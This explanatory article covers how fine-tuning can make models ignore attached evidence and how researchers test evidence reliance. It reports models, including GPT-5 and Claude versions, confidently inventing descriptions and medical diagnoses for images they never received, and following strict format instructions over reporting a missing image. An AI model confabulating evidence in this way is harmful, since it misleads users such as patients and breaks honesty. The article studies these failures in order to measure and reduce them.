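# Models that learn to ignore their evidence during fine-tuning

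## What does it mean for a model to ignore its evidence?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many current models also take in images. People often attach material to their questions, such as a contract, an X-ray, search results or the output of a program, and expect the answer to depend on it. Fine-tuning, the later and shorter part of a model's training, can weaken that dependence. The model then answers from what it learned earlier or from the wording of the question, and the attachment makes little difference. Test scores can keep rising while this happens, because a well-trained model can answer many test questions without the attachment.

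### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers run a model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each actual next token more probable. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned their reasoning model in three steps. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning took about nine.

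Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers, then train the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability of each one, token by token.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) requires two answers to every prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO doesn't need a reward model, a separate network that scores answers.

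In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem, determines which ones earn a reward. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at the same question and rates each one by its reward relative to the rest of the group, as described in *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection.

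In their standard forms, SFT, DPO and RLVR all train on the answer. None of them directly rewards a model for consulting a document, so the document affects training only as far as it makes the right answer easier to produce. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed several small open models through all three stages and found that the kinds of document the models used could shift from one stage to the next.

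### Evidence and prior

Evidence here means anything the model receives, besides the question, that bears on the answer, such as an image, a document, a tool result, or an observation of a web page or a room. The model's own written reasoning also counts, because the final answer is supposed to follow from it.

The prior is the answer the model would give using only its weights and the wording of the question. For facts, researchers also use the term parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. They call it a knowledge conflict when the evidence supports a different answer from the prior. For example, a passage saying that Lyon is the capital of France creates a knowledge conflict in any model that has learned that the capital is Paris.

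Whether a question needs its evidence therefore depends on the model as well as the question. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* with two nearly identical training examples. In one, the document says that Einstein loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument Einstein played. In the other, the name is Emmy. A pretrained model can answer the Einstein question without the document, but it has no way of knowing what Emmy played. They call the Emmy example context-critical because, without the document, the model assigns the correct answer a very low probability. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens, comparing the probability of each token in a training answer with and without the task input.

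### A definition, and a graded version of it

A model ignores its evidence on a given question when the evidence makes no difference to the probabilities of its answers:

*p*(answer | question, evidence) = *p*(answer | question)

The definition concerns the whole distribution of answers because a document can change the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, put false statements about official languages in front of 500 questions. In some cases the statement considerably raised the probability of the false answer but did not make it the model's top answer. By this definition, the model is not ignoring the document in those cases, although it is resisting it to some extent.

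The equation also has to hold across the range of documents that might have come with the question. A model that already gives Paris a probability near 1 will barely change its prediction when a document confirms Paris, but the same model might switch to Lyon if the document gave Lyon as the answer. An unchanged prediction on one document therefore doesn't show that the model ignores its evidence.

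Averaging over possible documents gives the graded version, which is the mutual information between evidence and answer with the question held fixed. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, call this quantity the susceptibility score:

*I*(E; A | q) = *H*(A | q) − *H*(A | E, q)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Imagine an observer who knows the question and wants to predict the model's answer. The score is how much the observer's uncertainty falls on learning which document the model had. Suppose half the documents say Paris and half say Lyon. If the model always follows its document, learning the document removes all of the observer's uncertainty, and the score is one bit. If the model follows its document nine times in ten, the score is about 0.53 bits. If it always answers Paris, the document doesn't help predict the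 answer, and the score is zero.

"The answer given the question alone" can mean two things. Du and colleagues average over the documents that might have been in the prompt, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use the prompt with no document in it. The results can differ because a model may answer differently when a document is present, whatever its content. A model that responds only to a document's presence still has zero evidence reliance, which is the extent to which the answer changes when the relevant content changes.

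Reliance also varies within a single model. Du and colleagues measured it on 122 kinds of fact. In a closer study of one model, they found lower susceptibility scores for people and places that appeared often in the training data, so a document has the least influence where the prior is strongest.

### Ninety questions out of a hundred

A constructed example shows why training might allow a model to ignore its evidence. Suppose there are 100 training questions, each with a document that determines the correct answer. The document agrees with the answer the model would give without it on 90 questions and disagrees on the other ten.

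| Behaviour | Correct on the 90 | Correct on the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the document | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Follows the document, reading it perfectly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Follows the document, reading it correctly 85% of the time | 76.5 | 8.5 | 85 |

A model that never reads the documents earns 90% of the available reward and fails every question on which document and memory conflict. It also earns more reward than a model that reads every document with moderate skill, so a model still learning to read may lose reward by trying. It would also score 90% on a test set with the same mixture, and you could not tell from that score that all the errors fall on the ten questions that needed the document.

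The ten conflicts do push the model the other way, but how strongly depends on the training method. Under SFT they produce large errors and therefore large corrections, although the model can also reduce those errors by memorising the ten answers. Under GRPO they may produce almost no correction. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) gives the probability that a group of five attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the chance that each attempt is right. If the model follows a conflicting document once in fifty attempts, fewer than one group in ten is mixed. In nearly all the other groups, every attempt is wrong, so the correctness rewards are equal and the algorithm can't learn from them.

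### Early cases in images and text

Researchers encountered this problem some years before today's language models. In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question about it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in the most widely used dataset of the time, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while viewing the photographs and tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one. A system with no access to the images scored 48% overall, compared with 60% for the best system that had them.

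To fix this, they paired each question with two similar photographs that had different answers. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because the wording of each question would still have revealed its answer. These photograph pairs are an early form of the counterfactual pair, in which changing one fact in the evidence changes the correct answer. The best system, trained on the old data, fell from 60% to 54% on the paired data. The drop was real but limited, so the system had been getting some information from the pictures.

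*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made the test harder by rearranging the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, white might be the most common colour in training and black in the test. The accuracy of one widely used system dropped from 56% to 27%. A system that saw only the question dropped from 48% to 20%, which suggests that most of the loss came from answering habits the two systems shared.

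The equivalent in text came from natural language inference, where a system must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, a large and popular dataset, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. When asked for a contradiction, they tended to use words like "nobody" and "no", or put a cat into a scene with dogs. Systems that also saw the premise relied on the same clues. The strongest of the three tested scored 93% where the word-counting classifier had succeeded and 73% where it had failed. Even 73% is far above chance, so here too the systems ignored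 the premise only in part.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar check on ten datasets. They found the leak in six, where their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always predicting the most common label. On the other four, the model did no better than the baseline.

These older systems learned most of their priors about answers from the dataset itself, so a careful designer could hope to remove those priors by balancing the dataset. A pretrained language model also has priors from pretraining. Even if the wording of a dataset's questions offers no clues to the answers, the model may be able to answer many of the questions without the evidence because they are about well-known subjects such as Einstein.

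### Failures that resemble ignoring

Misreading evidence is different from ignoring it, though both give wrong answers. When a model misreads a chart, its answers still change when the chart changes, but in the wrong way. In the Paris and Lyon example, a model that reversed every document would score a full bit of mutual information and get every question wrong. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from evidence reliance, which measures dependence.

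A model may answer as if it had evidence that it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. A user whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive a diagnosis. In that case the model had no evidence to ignore, but its reply may look just like one from a model that received the photograph and didn't use it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) concludes that telling the two cases apart requires comparing the model's responses with and without the image, because the output alone is not enough.

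Inventing details is a different fault from ignoring evidence. Asadi and colleagues use the word hallucination only for ungrounded details added within an otherwise valid setting, such as a made-up citation in an essay. A model can read an X-ray correctly, base its diagnosis on it, and still add a finding that is not there. A model can also ignore its evidence without saying anything false, as with the 90 easy questions.

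A model may also consider a document and reject it. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a prompt in which the latest census shockingly finds that Tagalog is the most commonly spoken language in Austria. A model that still names German as the official language may be behaving sensibly. Unlike a model that ignores its evidence, a model that distrusts a document would change its answer if given a more credible one.

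### Using evidence and learning from it

"The model uses images" and "the model learned from images" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. To separate them, Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same geometry problems. One version trained with the real diagrams. The other had blind training, in which a uniform gray canvas replaced every diagram. They then tested both versions with real diagrams.

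The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 17.5% of the test problems. Training with diagrams added 23.8 percentage points, and blind training, which replaced the diagrams with gray canvases, added 12.5. In a 7-billion-parameter model, blind training recovered 78% of the gain from training with diagrams. Without diagrams at test, however, neither trained 3-billion-parameter version gained more than about four points. Whatever ability the blind-trained model had to read diagrams predated the training, which improved its skill at the rest of the task. Better formatting does not account for this improvement, because blind training still recovered about half of the gain on problems where the untrained model already gave a recognisable answer.

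The documents in a text model's training examples can affect how it uses documents later. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports an experiment in which every supervised training example came with eight documents, and only the number of relevant ones varied. Models trained with more relevant documents were better at using a supporting document at test time, but they did worse with no document and were misled more often by a document that supported a wrong answer.

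## How can a test show whether an answer came from the evidence?

Researchers can test whether a model used its evidence by keeping the question fixed, changing the evidence, and comparing the answers. A single answer isn't enough, because a model can answer a question about an X-ray correctly and fluently without using the X-ray. The easiest test is to remove the evidence, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Researchers can also replace the evidence with something unrelated, change the one fact in it that decides the answer, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

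### Removing the evidence

Asadi and colleagues applied the removal test to images in two ways. In the first, they asked 200 questions about absent images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. Models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 graded the replies. A reply counted as a mirage, their term for a description of an image that the model never received, if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. The study covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic.

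The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common benchmark instruction to rely on the visual evidence. The invented details were specific and differed from model to model. When asked about the tissue on an absent slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. The researchers also asked Gemini 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent medical image. Its answers were skewed towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common.

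They then ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Gemini models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. They divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, each model kept 70–80% of its accuracy when the images were removed. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from having them.

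OpenAI had published a similar test some months earlier in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). The company removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Later models lost much of that improvement. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate on a missing-image version of CharXiv was about 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2 it was 88.8% when the prompts set strict rules for the form of the answer and 54% when they didn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness. On health questions, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing.

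Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations, which include invented attachments of any kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material on 93.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%. Their failure rates of 6–8% are far below those in the image studies, but the prompts differ too much to compare the rates directly.

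### Is a missing image a fair test?

One objection to all these results is that a question about an absent picture is a strange input, and a model's behaviour on strange inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training data for these models contain no absent or mismatched images. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing, so training can produce almost any behaviour in that case. A model that makes up a picture when it has none could still read pictures carefully whenever it has them.

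The results for GPT-5.2 support the objection. Its rate fell by 35 percentage points when OpenAI relaxed the rules about output. According to OpenAI, a prompt that demands only an integer creates a conflict between following the instruction and reporting that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction. The test partly measured how the model handled that conflict. Asadi and colleagues also found that models from the same developers reported missing images more often in the consumer apps than through the API. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference.

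A high mirage rate is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the images it does receive. It does show that the model may not detect a failed upload.

Accuracy without the image is more informative about evidence use. If a model can answer a question correctly without the image, a correct answer with the image doesn't show that the model used it. It doesn't show that the model ignored the image either, because a model may use an image even when it could answer without it.

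The objection is weaker for text, because a question without a document is a normal input, and the model's answer to it is its prior. Comparing the answers with and without the document shows whether the document moved the model away from that prior. But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the document, since the document may agree with the prior, as when it confirms that Paris is the capital of France.

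### Correcting for guesses

The mirage score gives credit for lucky guesses, a flaw that is easy to fix. Suppose a model answers 65% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images. If it guessed at random without them, it would score 50% and appear to have kept 77% of its accuracy.

Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy expected from guessing before they divide:

chance-corrected blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

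Chance is the average of 1/k over multiple-choice questions with k options, and zero for questions with free-form answers. A result of 1 means the model does as well without the images as with them, and 0 means it does no better than guessing without them. The table gives the results for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice questions of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected retention |
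|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK and MathVerse have almost the same ratio before the correction for guessing. But many BLINK questions offer few options, so guessing would produce most of the model's blind accuracy there. On MathVerse, the model can work out many answers from the text alone. Even MMStar's uncorrected ratio of 0.47 comes entirely from guessing.

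The same correction changes the results of Asadi and colleagues. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (44%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images it scored 61.5%, so the uncorrected ratio is 0.71. If each question has five options, chance is 20% and the corrected ratio is about 0.57, which is still large but below the headline range of 70–80%.

The correction needs a sensible value for chance. On HallusionBench, where the model answers yes-or-no questions in free text, retention is 0.79 if chance is set at zero and −0.26 if it is set at one half. The retention ratio also becomes useless when a model given the images barely beats guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Ye and colleagues report a value of −2.4 for one such case, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5.

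### Is the benchmark at fault?

Even after correction, a high blind score may reflect the questions more than the model. For example, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that can't process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percent. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

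This proves that the wording of ReXVQA questions gives away many of the answers. Scoring below the small model doesn't show that a frontier model ignored the X-rays, because none of the frontier models had the same training on the benchmark's patterns. A radiologist who examined the X-rays could score below the small model for the same reason.

How much accuracy a model keeps without images also depends on the questions. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, kept 73% of its accuracy without images on free-form questions from a common training collection, while InternVL3-9B, another open model, kept 49%. Both scored zero without images on questions about coordinates in specially constructed plots. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images improved accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

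The objection is largely right, and a blind score depends on both the model and the benchmark. But if the questions can be answered from the text alone, a high score with images still doesn't show that a model reads the images, even if it does.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean. The tester runs every candidate model without images, deletes each question that any model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three.

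| Benchmark | Model | All questions | After B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |

These models' results on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, are good evidence that they use images. When shown the images, they correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images. On MicroVQA, they did little or no better than guessing at random among five options.

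Part of the MicroVQA drop comes from the method. B-Clean keeps only questions that the models got wrong without images, so a model that gave the same answers with images would score zero, well below chance. The method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of a benchmark in which every question needed its image. The 77% that B-Clean removed from MicroVQA therefore overstates how many of its questions can be answered from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

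### Text clues and imagined pictures

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with saying nothing about the missing image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, saying nothing gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subject categories and lower accuracy in five. Asking for guesses would therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

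They suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise it proceeds as if it had an image, which somehow lets it use more of the patterns in the benchmark. They inferred this from the scores, without looking inside the model. Asking for a guess may also change how the model reasons in less interesting ways.

*Mirage Probes* examines a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, to distinguish two failures that look alike in the answers themselves. In the first, which the paper calls textual bias, the model answers from the question without using the picture. In the second, which it calls a spurious image, the model builds an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

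The experiments used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. The researchers labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it needed an image when it had none. To stop the wording from giving the label away, they paired slightly different phrasings of the same question that had led to different labels. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from activations recorded while the model had the image.

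Linear probes on the matched pairs were right 72–75% of the time on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and 57–68% of the time on MMMU-Pro and the medical benchmark MedXpertQA. Guessing would have scored 50%. The proposed explanation is that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, while the other two benchmarks produce a mixture that is harder for a single probe to detect.

A second measurement supports this. The Prior Harnessing Index compares the log-probability of the correct answer after the full question with its log-probability after a bare "What is the answer?":

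PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | bare prompt)

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the question text made the right answer more likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less likely. Yet the model often gave the same reply there with and without the image, which textual bias alone doesn't easily explain.

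The distinction matters because cleaning up the wording of questions could fix textual bias but would probably not fix spurious images. The evidence for the distinction is still thin. A model may give the same answer with and without an image because the image supports the answer it would have given without one, and the labels would wrongly count that answer as a mirage. *Mirage Probes* is also correlational and presents the two-failure account as a hypothesis. A direct test would alter the suspected internal representation and check whether the answer changes.

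### Replacing the evidence with something unrelated

A replacement test swaps the image in the prompt for one unrelated to the question, so the input keeps its usual form. This resembles common accidents, such as a hospital system attaching the wrong patient's scan or an agent receiving an old screenshot.

Ahmed and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions, each with four different images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain, and a wrong one from another domain. An automatic judge received a caption of the image the model had been shown. A reply passed if it acknowledged the problem or correctly described the unrelated image. The caption makes the judge fairer than one that checks only for expressions of doubt, since a model that correctly describes the wrong image has clearly used it. Before any special training, the models still failed on 45–88% of the three kinds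 of invalid input.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, ran the same four conditions on 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. With an ordinary prompt, the models wrongly answered 76–100% of the invalid inputs, which made up three quarters of the total (57.3–75.0% of all inputs). Asking the models to classify the image before answering helped the stronger ones, but the weaker ones still treated most images as relevant.

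When a test replaces the image with a different chest X-ray, the new X-ray may happen to answer the question, in which case answering it isn't a mistake. Ahmed and colleagues found only two plausible cases of this among 3,000 same-domain pairs in their training data, but people also find same-domain examples hard to judge. Their two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such examples, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

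A model can also pass the test by recognising only what kind of picture it has been given. It could reject every street scene offered in place of an X-ray and still never use the details that distinguish one patient's X-ray from another's.

### Changing the one fact that decides the answer

Counterfactual pairs, in which one changed fact changes the correct answer, test whether an answer depends on details in the evidence. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a plot contains eight labelled points, and the question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second plot, only K8 has moved, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

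They score such pairs by pair accuracy, which gives credit only when both answers are right:

pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *C*₁*C*₂

*N* is the number of pairs. *C*₁ is 1 if the model answers the first image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *C*₂ is the same for the second image. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer twice, because the question is identical both times. If it answers −1, then *C*₁ is 1 and *C*₂ is 0. If it answers 6, the values are reversed, and with any other answer both are 0. The product is zero for every pair, so pair accuracy is zero. By ordinary accuracy, a model that always answered −1 would score 50% on this pair.

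The proof assumes that the model doesn't answer at random. A model that ignored the image and picked −1 or 6 with equal probability for each plot would get both plots right a quarter of the time. Testers can avoid this by always taking the model's most probable answer, as Ye and colleagues did, or by using questions with many possible answers.

High pair accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the answers depend on the relevant fact. Low pair accuracy is harder to interpret, but the wrong answers can help. A model that answers −1 for both plots has not responded to the move, while one that answers −1 and then 5 has responded but misread the new position.

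Ye and colleagues narrowed down the cause of errors by giving the model more help with the same scene. One version of the question names K8 as the lowest point, and another also marks it with an arrow. On crowded plots with 20 points, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right 42.5% of the time when it had to find the point itself, 62% when the question named the point, and 61% when there was also an arrow. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to find the right point rather than from ignoring the plot.

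The pairs also have to be free of accidental clues. If editing a picture changed its file size or left a visible trace, a model could learn to tell the two versions apart without reading the plot. Ye and colleagues trained four simple classifiers to distinguish the versions by features such as file size and image statistics, and based their main result on a set where the classifiers did little better than chance. They also confirmed that accuracy fell to zero when a gray canvas replaced the plot. Computer-drawn plots make these checks easy. Changing exactly one fact in a photograph or a medical scan is much harder, so there is less evidence of this quality about the images people actually upload.

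### Changing a fact in a document

For text, a simple way to make a counterfactual pair is entity substitution, which Longpre and colleagues used in 2021 to study question-answering models. The tester replaces the name that answers the question with another name of the same type, such as a different person or city, throughout the passage. The model is given the question with the edited passage. If it answers with the new name, the answer came from the passage, but if it answers with the old name, it may have answered from memory.

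A convenient summary is the number of old answers divided by the total number of old and new answers. If a model gives the new name on 70 questions, the old name on 20 and something else on ten, the ratio is 20/90, or 22%. The ten other answers should be considered separately, because the edit may have confused the model without making it answer from memory. It also makes sense to include only questions that the model answers correctly with the original passage, since otherwise there is no clear old answer.

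The method is easy to apply to thousands of passages, but it often produces nonsense. For example, a program might replace Neil Armstrong with Marie Curie in a passage about the first person to walk on the Moon. The edited passage may then say that Curie, a former Navy pilot from Ohio, landed with Apollo 11 in 1969. Curie died in 1934, and all the other details point to Armstrong. A model that answers "Neil Armstrong" may have ignored the passage, or it may have used those details to infer that the name was wrong.

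An entity substitution test is more trustworthy when the model gives the new name than when it gives the old one. Rewriting the whole passage to agree with the new answer removes contradictions within the passage, though it may still conflict with what the model knows. Passages about invented people avoid that conflict too, but they test only whether the model can read, not whether it follows a document that contradicts a strong prior.

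### Changes that should leave the answer alone

A changed answer shows that the model responded to something in the evidence, but not necessarily to the relevant part. Some models might change their answers after almost any edit. To check for this, Ye and colleagues included invariance pairs, in which the image changes but the correct answer stays the same. These pairs made up a third of the collection. Another third resembled the K8 example, and in the rest, the edit changed which point the question referred to, such as the lowest one.

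Invariance pairs, whose answers should stay the same, can't show on their own that a model uses its evidence, because a model that ignores the evidence also passes whenever it knows or guesses the answer. They become useful alongside pairs whose answers should change. The K8 plots can provide both kinds of pair. If the question is "Which labeled point has the smallest y-coordinate?", the answer is K8 in both plots, although the point has moved across the page. A model that gives −1 and then 6 for the coordinate, and K8 both times for the label, has changed its answer only where the point's move required it.

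In a document, the equivalent test changes a date or name that is irrelevant to the question, or rewords the decisive sentence without altering its meaning. Researchers can test a model's written reasoning in a similar way, by editing one step and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly. Each result covers only the kinds of change the tester tried, so a model that tracks the position of a point in a plot may still overlook a small fracture in an X-ray.

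## Why does instruction tuning weaken a model's reliance on documents?

Instruction tuning is the SFT that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. At first it makes the model better at using documents, as you would expect when many of the training instructions come with a text to summarise or answer from. But Goyal and colleagues, who came up with the Einstein and Emmy examples, found that reliance on documents soon starts to fall again, while scores on ordinary tests keep rising. They call this context-parametric inversion and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

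### The rise and the fall

The researchers tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters each (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). They tested each model on knowledge conflicts every 50 training steps. They also tracked its scores on four standard benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

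Entity substitution often leaves mentions of the old answer in a passage, so the researchers built new conflict datasets. One has biographies of 500 real people, written to the same pattern so that a program could reliably replace names and achievements. Another has 400 questions about passages in which ChatGPT described invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat, and the model has to name the capital of Afghanistan. The last dataset has instructions in place of documents. For example, the model has to write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", although the usual saying ends in "fonder".

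Before tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B followed the prompt in about 30% of these conflicts. The figure rose to 60% early in training and then dropped to around 35%, so the model lost most of its early gain but still followed the prompt slightly more often than it had before tuning. On the invented world events alone, the figure climbed from 40% to almost 90% before declining.

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse after seeing the same examples too many times, doesn't fit this pattern, because reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Ordinary forgetting doesn't fit either, because reliance rose before it fell and the benchmark scores kept improving. Even SQuAD, the reading comprehension benchmark, could easily fail to reveal the problem, since its passages agree with the facts. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the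 fall in reliance.

### Which examples cause it?

Instruction tuning can shift a model towards its prior knowledge even for facts that the tuning data do not cover. Goyal and colleagues tested whether memorisation explains the shift, since a model tuned on repeated statements that the capital of France is Paris may become less likely to follow a passage that says Lyon. They removed the examples in Alpaca that mention a country or a capital city, about 5% of the total, then tuned Llama2-7B on the rest and tested it on capitals. The model's reliance on the passages still rose and then fell during tuning.

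The small number of documents in Alpaca does not seem to fully explain the fall in reliance on them. Only about 30% of its examples come with a context, and the others may teach the model to answer from memory, but reliance still fell when the model was trained on that 30% alone. It also fell when the model was trained on SQuAD, in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

Removing the training examples that the model could answer without their context nearly stopped the decline in its reliance on context. The researchers measured how well the model predicted each training answer without the context, and discarded the 25% that it predicted best. Reliance barely dropped when the model was trained on the remaining Alpaca examples, and did not drop at all with SQuAD filtered in the same way. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain this, because reliance had still fallen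 when the researchers kept only the examples with a context, which discarded far more data. However, filtering lowered the scores on standard benchmarks.

This is good evidence that redundant examples, in which the context adds little to what the model can already predict, cause most of the fall. An example can be partly redundant even when its subject is unfamiliar to the model. During SFT, the model predicts each token of the training answer from the context and the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the context names a country and the answer lists its five top goalscorers. The first player's name reveals the country, so the model can predict the other four names without using the context again.

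### How training can change direction

To explain why reliance rises before it falls, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use a mechanism called attention, which gives each input token a weight. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the prediction. In the simplified model, an input has only three tokens, such as "Bangkok" (the context), "Thailand" (the subject) and "capital" (the relation). The score of each possible answer is a weighted sum:

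score = *a*₁*v*(context) + *a*₂*v*(subject) + *a*₃*v*(relation)

The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the attention on each token and add up to 1. The function *v* measures how strongly a token supports the answer. In a context-critical example, only the context supports the right answer. In a redundant example, the subject also supports it, and more strongly than the context does, because the model memorised the fact in pretraining.

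The proof holds *v* fixed and trains only the attention. It assumes at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. At the start, the model gets the context-critical examples badly wrong, so they dominate the first update and attention moves from the subject to the context. Once the errors on those examples shrink, the redundant examples dominate the second update and move attention back to the subject, which predicts their answers better than the context does. When the context and the subject support different answers, the model's preference for the context's answer peaks after the first update and falls after the second.

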